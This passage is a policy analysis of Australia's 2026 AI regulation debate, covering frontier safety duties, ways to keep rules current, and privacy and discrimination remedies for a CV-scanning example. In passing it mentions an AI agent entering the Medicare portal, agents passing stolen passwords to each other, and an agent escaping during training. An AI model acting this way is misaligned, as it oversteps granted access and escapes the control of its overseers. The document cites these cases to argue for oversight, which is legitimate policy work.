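Albanese made his fullest case for binding AI rules in his July speech, which was mostly about data centres. He extended it to the safety of AI models only after the Medicare portal incident. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, gave the best summary of the argument at the November press conference. He wanted to make sure that "our laws and our systems keep pace with the technology", Information Age reported.

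Put together, Albanese's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Australia can't stop AI. Albanese said in July that no government could "press pause on all of this", and that trying to would leave the country open to "risks created elsewhere".
2. Australia can still shape AI, and early rules do this better than late ones.
3. Social media shows the cost of waiting.
4. The public will accept AI only if the government deals with people's concerns, including those about safety.
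5. The government should therefore make binding rules now, and make them flexible enough to keep up.

In September, Albanese mainly complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report the incident. By November he was making the broader point that the direct effects were minor but in other areas "there might be more serious implications". That is a sensible way to treat a near miss, since waiting for a disaster to show whether the law was adequate would risk serious harm. He went too far when he said the incident "can't be allowed to happen again", because no law can guarantee that it won't.

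Albanese made a similar case at the United Nations in September. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reported that he supported stronger safeguards as Australia joined calls for human oversight of AI. International rules would help with risks created in other countries. However, none of the six duties he announced in Australia explicitly requires human oversight.

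### Whether a government can pause AI

Albanese said no government could pause all of AI, which is hard to dispute for a country with none of the leading developers. Governments can pause parts of it, however. As ADM+S pointed out, New York began a one-year moratorium on new data centres hours before his July speech. There were growing calls for Australia to do the same, though a moratorium on Australian data centres would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal.

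Albanese also said that Australia wouldn't want a pause, citing benefits such as new cancer screening tools and less paperwork for small businesses. Someone who thinks the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe might accept these benefits and still want an international agreement to slow down, and Albanese's point about acting alone doesn't address that position.

Instead of pausing all AI, a regulator could also hold back one dangerous model while people kept using the others. The July speech contains no argument against such a power, but the November duties don't include it.

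### Early rules and late rules

Albanese told the ABC on the evening of the July speech that he would rather get ahead of problems than try to "retrofit" solutions. He was answering a question about power bills. The argument works best for data centres, which are hard to move once built.

Models are different because developers replace them often. If a rule comes too late for this year's model, it can still apply to next year's. The main exception is open-weight models, because their developers can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

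Early rules also have to be written before anyone knows what harm a technology will do. A new technology is fairly easy to control, but by the time its harm is clear, it is much harder to change. This is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. The European Union faced it with its AI Act. The European Commission published a draft in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models.

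The dilemma is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. A law that prescribes a particular technical safeguard may well pick the wrong one. A duty to report incidents is much safer to introduce early, because it is useful however the technology develops. The reports would also help the government write better rules later. Of the six duties, rapid notification therefore has the best claim to be urgent.

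### What social media shows

Albanese announced a social media ban for under-16s in September 2024. In July he recalled that critics had told the government it was too late and too hard, but said that more than 20 countries had since introduced age restrictions or were doing so. He asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had set these limits a decade earlier.

This example proves less than Albanese suggests. The number of countries copying the ban shows that Australia had influence, but it doesn't show that the ban works. When Albanese and Wells, the communications minister, introduced the ban in *Press conference* a month before it took effect, Albanese conceded that nobody was arguing the laws would be "perfect in their implementation".

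The social media example also counts against his claim that governments can't return to an issue later, because Australia did impose rules on the companies after they had become rich and powerful. But those rules could not undo the harm that teenagers had already suffered, so the example still supports the claim that waiting is harmful.

It is also hard to know what a good law would have looked like ten years earlier, which is a better argument for flexible rules than for early ones. TikTok did not launch outside China until 2017, so a 2016 law that named the platforms it covered would have missed it, while one that covered any service with certain features might have worked.

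Finally, a social media ban applies to accounts that Australians use, so regulators can check whether a 14-year-old can open one. But much of the danger from frontier AI could come from a model that no Australian has an account with. To prevent that harm, Australia would have to influence how a foreign company trains and tests its models, which is a much bigger demand.

### Safety and public consent

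Albanese told the ABC that the government builds social licence by dealing with people's legitimate concerns in an "open, frank, and clear way". His interviewer, Sarah Ferguson, replied that Ed Husic, the former industry minister, thought the term was almost meaningless for such a powerful technology. Albanese said that companies, like the ABC, want a social licence. That is probably true, but he didn't explain how the public could withdraw the licence from a company it no longer trusted.

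People can use AI without much confidence in it. Research by the payroll company ADP, which Dynamic Business reported in November, found that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, but only 13% expected it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities in the coming year. If public consent only means using the products, AI companies already have a lot of it.

Public consent matters more for data centres, because residents can object to them and state governments can refuse permission. After the August meeting of National Cabinet, Albanese linked the centres' social licence to keeping energy costs low (*Press conference*). A rule about securing unreleased models does not affect power bills. It would win public consent only if voters heard about it and cared, which was unlikely before the Medicare incident and is somewhat more likely now.

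Safety rules could reduce trust at first. If companies have to report incidents and the government publishes them, Australians will read about failures they would otherwise never have heard of. That isn't a reason to drop the reporting duty, but the government shouldn't judge it by whether people feel reassured.

### Ways to keep a law up to date

In July, Albanese said he wanted a law that could deal with issues "in real time", without officials having to consider every change to the technology. Four legal devices could help, and the government could combine them.

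The simplest way for the law to keep pace with AI is to put a broad duty in the Act itself. Australian work safety law already requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever equipment they use. A duty to manage serious risks from AI could likewise cover risks nobody had foreseen when Parliament passed it. However, a company may not know exactly what the duty requires until a regulator or court decides.

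More detailed rules from a minister or the regulator can fill that gap. The government normally has to table such rules in both Houses within six sitting days of registering them. Members then have fifteen sitting days to start the process of striking them down. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so this can take months, and the rules usually apply in the meantime.

The drafters will have to be careful with outside standards. If a rule requires companies to follow an international standard on AI security, it would generally refer to the version that existed when the rule began, even if experts later replaced it with a better one, unless the Act says otherwise. The Act could solve this by allowing automatic updates, but a committee overseas could then change what Australian law requires.

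The third device is technical advice. In the National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources already gave the AI Safety Institute the job of helping ministers and regulators keep the law up to date. The new duty to allow independent evaluation could make the institute's advice much better, because it might see a dangerous ability before the public does. But advice is only useful if someone has to respond to it, so the bill could require the regulator to publish a response within, say, 60 days.

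The fourth is continuing review by Parliament, perhaps through the ongoing inquiry that the Joint Select Committee proposed in its October letter. Such an inquiry would need to be independent of the government whose rules it reviewed. According to The Queenslander, Senator David Pocock complained that the committee's chair had no time to consider changes after the Prime Minister's office marked up that letter.

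By late August, though, Australia already had a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, a similar inquiry in New South Wales and plans for a royal commission in South Australia, as Webb and colleagues noted. Another committee would be most useful if the government had to respond to its recommendations by a deadline, since it took sixteen months to respond to the last Senate committee on AI.

Other places have divided this work differently. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. In California, a state agency will advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions in its frontier AI law, but legislators have to make any changes. This is slower than the European method but keeps more control with the legislature.

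### A new risk under the sixth duty

The sixth of the November duties would require companies to respond to updated standards and rules. Suppose that in 2029 the AI Safety Institute discovers that agents from different companies sometimes pass stolen passwords to each other when they meet on the same website. No company has noticed, because each one tests its agents alone. The response might go like this:

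1. In the first week, the institute tells the regulator and the developers. The duty to manage serious risks already applies, so the regulator can ask each developer what it is doing about the problem.
2. Over the next two months, the regulator drafts a rule that developers must also test their agents alongside other companies' agents. It asks the companies and outside experts for comments.
3. In week 10, the regulator makes the rule and gives companies three months to comply.
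4. The government tables the rule in Parliament, where either House can strike it down.
5. In about week 23, the sixth duty takes full effect. A developer that hasn't added the test is breaking the law, although Parliament never voted on this kind of testing.

The whole process would take about five months, though this is only a guess because the government hasn't written the bill. That would be quick for Australian AI policy. Without the sixth duty, the regulator could still rely on the duty to manage serious risks, but it might have to persuade a court that this duty included joint testing.

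The main problem for companies is uncertainty. A developer might be halfway through training a model when the regulator issues the rule, and might need a competitor's cooperation to run the test. If the regulator made several such rules a year, a small developer could spend more time keeping up with the changes than improving its safety. A minimum notice period would help. The regulator could have a separate power to make emergency rules, which should expire after six months unless the regulator puts them through the full process.

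Parliament would lose some control, because it would be voting for a duty to follow rules it hadn't seen, with potentially very large penalties for companies that don't. Either House could later reject a rule but couldn't rewrite it, so members who liked most of a rule would have to accept or reject the whole thing. The most important decisions should therefore stay in the Act, including the maximum penalties, the regulator's powers to investigate and the kinds of harm its rules can address. The details of testing can safely go in the rules, because they will become outdated fastest and few members of Parliament will have strong views on them.

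### One premise and two conclusions

The government was already citing rapid change in December 2025, when it wanted to rely on existing law. The National AI Plan described the technology as fast-moving and said "regulation must keep pace", so the government would keep assessing whether its existing laws were suitable. The government repeated the phrase in its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, and confirmed in the next sentence that established laws would remain the foundation.

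The premise that technology changes quickly can support either relying on existing law or passing a new one. A law written for today's AI may soon be out of date, which favours older laws that apply to conduct whatever the tool. But rapid change can also produce harms that those laws don't cover, which favours a new one. The Productivity Commission emphasised the risk of outdated law when it called for AI-specific law only as a last resort. The November package responds to the risk of harms that existing laws don't cover.

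One way to choose between them is to ask whether any existing law applies to the company best able to prevent the harm, and whether anyone would find out in time. Existing law does much better on both counts with a chatbot that misleads customers than with an agent that escapes during training.

The case for a new law also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary duty to report incidents would waste some staff time, and Parliament could repeal it. Without such a duty, the government could again spend months unaware that an AI agent had entered one of its systems. The case is less clear for a strict rule on how companies train their models, because a badly designed rule could drive away investment without making anyone safer.

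So the evidence supports a new law for frontier developers, at least on reporting and basic security, but it doesn't show that existing law is inadequate for every use of AI. Rapid change alone can't explain why the government changed its mind, since AI was also advancing quickly in April.

### How quickly the government has moved

If the bill reaches Parliament in February 2027, it will arrive 29 months after the government proposed binding guardrails.

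| Period | Approximate length | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 15 months | Consulted on binding guardrails, then set them aside |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | 7 months | Relied on existing law |
| July 2026 to February 2027 | 7 months | Designed and drafted the AI Standards legislation |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the two sets of rules overlap only on the most powerful models.

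The government spent most of the 29 months deciding whether to have a law. It moved quickly on the social media ban once it had decided. Albanese announced the ban in the same month as the guardrails proposal, and Parliament passed it that November. The devices for updating rules would therefore fix only part of the problem, because they can't speed up changes to an Act until a government has decided to introduce one.

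The timetable is already tight. In August, Albanese expected draft legislation by the end of the year, so by early December the government had less than a month left. The target is also a little unclear, because Albanese and two other ministers said in a July media release that they expected the standards to be "legislated early next year", not just introduced by then.

### Whether Australia is a first mover

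In July, just after discussing the location, energy and water use of data centres, Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single national framework. The media release made a similar claim about a framework for large data centres and AI training. Neither claim was about the safety of frontier models, where Australia is clearly not first.

| Law | Became law | When duties for developers of advanced models began |
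|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Australia's AI Standards legislation | No bill yet | No date set |

A bill in February 2027 would come eighteen months after the EU's duties began and thirteen months after California's. Australia would not be the first country to impose such duties either, because South Korea's national AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for very powerful models.

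Australia could still be the first to combine rules on data centres, creators' rights and frontier safety in one law. A combined law might be useful to a company that wants to build a data centre and train a model in it, but it wouldn't make the safety rules any earlier.

Albanese's argument holds even if other countries regulate first, as long as Australia's rules arrive before the worst harm does. Regulating later also has some advantages. In the same speech, he said that Australia should learn from other countries. By early 2027, Australia's drafters will have more than a year of experience from California to study, including which incidents companies reported and which the state law's narrow definition left out.

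## High-risk AI uses outside the frontier rules

Suppose a transport company with 400 staff buys a CV scanner that an Australian software firm built on a small, ordinary language model. The 2024 proposal covered both general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as hiring, so it would have given both companies duties, and perhaps the model's developer. The frontier duties announced in November 2026 would probably apply to none of the three. A credit-scoring system built the same way would also fall outside them.

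A more powerful model would change little. If the software firm had used one of OpenAI's most capable models, OpenAI would have to manage serious risks from the model, though these might not include bias in hiring. The software firm and the employer would still have no duties under the November plan.

The government is dealing with this kind of harm through other laws. It set out its programme on 20 July 2026, five days after Albanese promised the AI Standards legislation.

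### The five priorities of July 2026

Rowland, Wells and colleagues named five areas of work in *AI Consumer safety priorities* and gave each a lead minister, but only one of the five areas has since become law.

| Priority | Lead minister | How it would protect people | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Anika Wells, communications | Online services must find and reduce foreseeable risks to their users | Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026; it takes effect in a year |
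| Privacy reform | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General | Organisations may handle personal information only in ways that are "fair and reasonable" | Draft bill; submissions closed on 18 September 2026 |
| Workplace safety | Amanda Rishworth, employment | Government, employers and unions work on AI policy in a joint forum | Under discussion when announced, with no draft law |
| Consumer law | Andrew Leigh, assistant minister for competition | Possible new rules on personalised prices and AI shopping agents | Options under study when announced, with no draft law |
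| Automated government decisions | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General | A framework for how federal agencies automate decisions | In development when announced; an earlier consultation closed in January 2025 |

The workplace forum is consultative, so it can only recommend rules on hiring software. The consumer law work is also at an early stage. It covers what the law firm Gadens describes as retail surveillance pricing, where a shop uses AI and personal data to guess how much each customer is willing to pay. It also covers agents that buy things for people with little supervision. If an agent orders the wrong fridge, someone has to decide whether the customer, the shop or the agent's developer pays for the mistake.

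The painful history behind the fifth priority includes Robodebt, a federal scheme that relied on automated income averaging and raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In July 2023, a royal commission recommended reform of automated decisions. Even finding out where agencies use automation has been slow. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy and freedom of information, looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four (17%) disclosed in their required public information that they did so. Another two (9%) were probably automating decisions without disclosing it there, and the OAIC couldn't tell for the other 17 (74%).

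People can challenge a federal agency's decision, for example by seeking review in a tribunal or court or by complaining to the Ombudsman. A private employer's decision is much harder to challenge.

### What the digital duty of care covers

The government's basic idea is that online services should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) records that an official review found the online safety framework had not kept pace with rapid changes online. Burke's argument for the frontier duties is similar, but the government applied this one to services that people already use.

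According to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), the new law replaces a mix of industry codes and safety rules. Services will have to assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features such as endless scrolling. Social media platforms must let users turn off algorithmic feeds, and AI chatbots must not build emotional intimacy with children. Low-risk services, such as a café's website, are exempt.

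The right to sue was added late. Tina Popa, a law lecturer quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), pointed out that the original version of the legislation aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated right to compensation afterwards. Users can now go to court themselves or take a dispute to an outside complaints body, which should be faster.

None of this is likely to help someone rejected by the CV scanner. The law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, and addresses seriously harmful material and conduct, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The scanner runs inside an employer's recruitment system and shows applicants nothing. The law might be more likely to cover a chatbot that interviews candidates, but an unfair rejection still doesn't look like the kind of harm Parliament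 had in mind.

### Privacy rules, in force and in draft

Parliament passed the privacy rules on automated decisions in 2024, so they are separate from the reforms promised in July. They start on 10 December 2026. According to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), they apply when three conditions are met:

1. An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
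2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, for better or worse.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then explain in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help a person make. The term "computer program" covers a keyword filter written twenty years ago as well as a language model, so these rules are broader than most proposed AI laws.

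The Privacy Act's transparency rules for automated decisions cover federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover of more than $3 million and some smaller ones. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the rules also apply to new decisions based on old data. An employer that runs CVs from 2025 through a scanner in January 2027 therefore has to disclose this in its privacy policy. If it doesn't, the OAIC can issue a compliance notice or an infringement notice, according to another law firm, Johnson Winter Slattery (2025).

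The rules only require disclosure. They give no one a right to contest a decision, ask how it was made or receive personal notice of it. An employer whose scanner performs very badly still complies if its privacy policy accurately describes how the scanner is used.

The draft privacy bill would go further. Rowland released it on 31 August, and *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Rowland, 2026) presented it partly as a response to risks from AI. The bill's central test would require every organisation covered by the Privacy Act to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. *Privacy Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) says no single factor is decisive and lists several to weigh, such as what a reasonable person would expect, whether less information would do, and whether the person had a genuine choice.

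Two parts of the draft could matter a lot for hiring. Organisations would have to consider possible harm to people, including unlawful discrimination. The department thinks a practice is unlikely to be proportionate if it poses a significant risk to individuals and mainly benefits the organisation, which could well describe careless use of a CV scanner. The bill would also treat sensitive information that an organisation infers from other data as information it has collected. If a scanner inferred from a gap in an applicant's CV that they had been ill, and the employer used that inference, the employer would generally need the applicant's consent.

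In *A new era for privacy in Australia* (2026), the law firm Sparke Helmore expected Parliament to consider the bill in November 2026 and the law to start in 2027, but the bill still appears to be a draft. It would keep the exemptions for most businesses with a turnover below $3 million and for employee records. The employee records exemption covers an employer's handling of records about current and former staff, so it shouldn't affect an outside applicant, but it could affect an employee who uses the same system to apply for a promotion.

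### Two applicants the scanner rejects

Ana and Joe are both well qualified and apply for a depot manager job at the transport company. The scanner scores each CV out of 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. It marks Ana down because she spent four years raising her children. Joe has laid out his CV in two columns, so the scanner mixes up his dates and records that he hasn't worked since 2015. Both score below 60 and get the same polite rejection email.

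#### Under the voluntary standard

Nobody has to act. If the employer had chosen to follow the 2024 standard, it would have tested the scanner, told applicants about it and given them a way to challenge a rejection. Ana and Joe could then have asked for a person to read their CVs, and that person would probably have found Joe's problem in about two minutes.

If the employer ignored the standard, the applicants would learn nothing from it and have no remedy under it. This is a realistic possibility, since few organisations in Fifth Quadrant's 2025 survey had a way to remedy such harm. Even an employer that followed the standard could reread both CVs and reject Ana again for the same career break.

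#### Under the 2024 proposal

The software firm would have had to test the scanner and have it assessed before selling it. A decent test would have compared results for men and women and tried different CV layouts, so the firm might have fixed both faults before Ana or Joe applied.

The employer would have had to tell Ana and Joe about the scanner and let them complain. If it had no complaints process, it would have been breaking the law, and a regulator could have stepped in. The proposal didn't include a right to compensation, so Joe would have got a second look at his CV but no money if the job had already gone to someone else.

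#### Under the National AI Plan

The 2025 plan left the case to existing law, which treats Ana and Joe very differently.

Ana may have a claim for indirect sex discrimination, because women are more likely than men to take long career breaks for childcare. She would first complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which investigates complaints and tries to settle them. If that failed, she could go to a federal court, which could order compensation. She would have to show that the scanner's treatment of career breaks disadvantages women, and the employer would then have to show that this treatment was reasonable.

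The employer must also take reasonable steps to prevent sex discrimination at work. This arguably includes checking its hiring software, though the law doesn't set a specific test. The software firm has no clear duty of its own to Ana, and a claim against it would be harder.

Joe has no discrimination claim because a CV's two-column layout is not a protected characteristic. No general law requires a private employer to hire the best candidate or to read applications properly. Under the Privacy Act, Joe could ask for the information the company holds about him and have his work history corrected, which might help with his next application but won't get him this job.

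Under the plan, the employer did not have to tell Ana or Joe that software had rejected them. Ana would have had little reason to suspect discrimination, and Joe would probably have assumed that another applicant was better. Regulators would struggle to notice this gap in the law, because people seldom complain about a system they don't know exists.

#### Under the law as it stands

From 10 December 2026, the employer will have to disclose the scanner in its privacy policy. Because the scanner rejects people on its own, the policy should list these rejections among the decisions made solely by a program. If a recruiter made the final choice from the scanner's ranking, the employer would probably still have to disclose it, especially if the recruiter read only the top 20 of 500 CVs. The OAIC's consultation included a case of generative AI with human oversight, which suggests it saw some uncertainty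 here.

An applicant who reads the policy will learn that the company uses software to score CVs and reject some people. Ana and Joe still won't learn their scores, the pass mark or why they were rejected. They could ask for their scores under their existing right to see their personal information, although the employer can withhold some commercially sensitive evaluations.

Their remedies stay the same. Ana has a slightly better chance of bringing her claim because she may now suspect the scanner, but she still has to find out how it treated other women. Joe can correct his dates. If the employer leaves the scanner out of its privacy policy, the OAIC can take action, but neither of them would get a new chance at the job. If the company were small enough to be exempt from the Privacy Act, they would have neither the disclosure nor the right to see their scores, though Ana could still bring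 a discrimination claim.

They would be better protected if they had applied to a public body in Western Australia. Since July 2026, the state's privacy law has required the bodies it covers to tell people when they use automation to make significant decisions about them, explain on request how the automation works, and let people ask for human intervention. The OAIC calls the federal rule less onerous. Its research found that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information. A line in a privacy policy meets that expectation only in a technical sense.

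### Whether separate laws are enough

The case for specialist laws is strongest where the harm is specific. The digital duty of care has a rule against companion chatbots engaging in emotional intimacy with a 12-year-old. The ten guardrails had no such rule, though they would have required the chatbot's developer to assess risks and keep records. Personalised pricing, unfair dismissal and wrongful welfare debts also need different remedies, and the people who already handle these disputes know far more about them than a new AI regulator would.

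Separate laws can also pass one at a time. The government committed to the digital duty of care in late 2024, soon after it proposed the guardrails, and two years later only the duty of care is law. The Attorney-General's Department also argues that its fair and reasonable test can adapt as technology changes because it is based on principles. Experience overseas gives the government some support too. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, noted that the European Commission had moved to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act and delay others after developers complained that it slowed them down.

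The legal researcher Henry Fraser (2026) argued in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* that most of the priorities in the July package were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. The Attorney-General had committed in 2024 to consulting on the second round of privacy reform. Treasury had concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI, so it was odd to see AI consumer risks listed as a priority nine months later. Fraser also noted that the government had spent 15 months and $200,000 setting up an expert body on AI, then scrapped it in February 2026.

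Fraser's main complaint was that nobody seemed responsible for coordinating the different measures. The Office of AI is the obvious candidate, but when he wrote, it wasn't clear whether it would be involved in the five priorities. He saw the digital duty of care as potentially promising because it could be general enough to cover many kinds of harm from AI.

The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) criticised the September draft for its limited reach and pointed out that risks to fundamental rights are central to the EU's law on online platforms. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons questioned whether the privacy bill would be enough for an economy driven by AI, since it keeps the exemptions for small businesses and employee records.

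Even if the privacy bill and the other reforms all go ahead, they could still leave gaps. Joe's case is the clearest example. His rejection isn't discrimination, a consumer problem or harmful online content, so it isn't clearly covered by any of the specialist laws. The 2024 proposal would have covered it because its duties applied to the system, however the law classified the harm. Ana is protected by a good specialist law, but it works mostly after she has been rejected and only if she finds out why.

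The government could fix much of this without an AI Act. It could add notice and human review to the federal Privacy Act, as Western Australia has done for its public bodies, and apply them to private employers too. Testing before sale is harder to fit into existing law, because workplace and privacy law deal mainly with the employer. The software firm is in the best position to find both faults, but it doesn't employ anyone who uses the scanner and may never hold an applicant's CV. A short law requiring companies to test hiring software before they sell it would fill that gap. Similar laws could cover credit, housing and insurance, but if four or five were needed, it might be better to put the duty in a single law.
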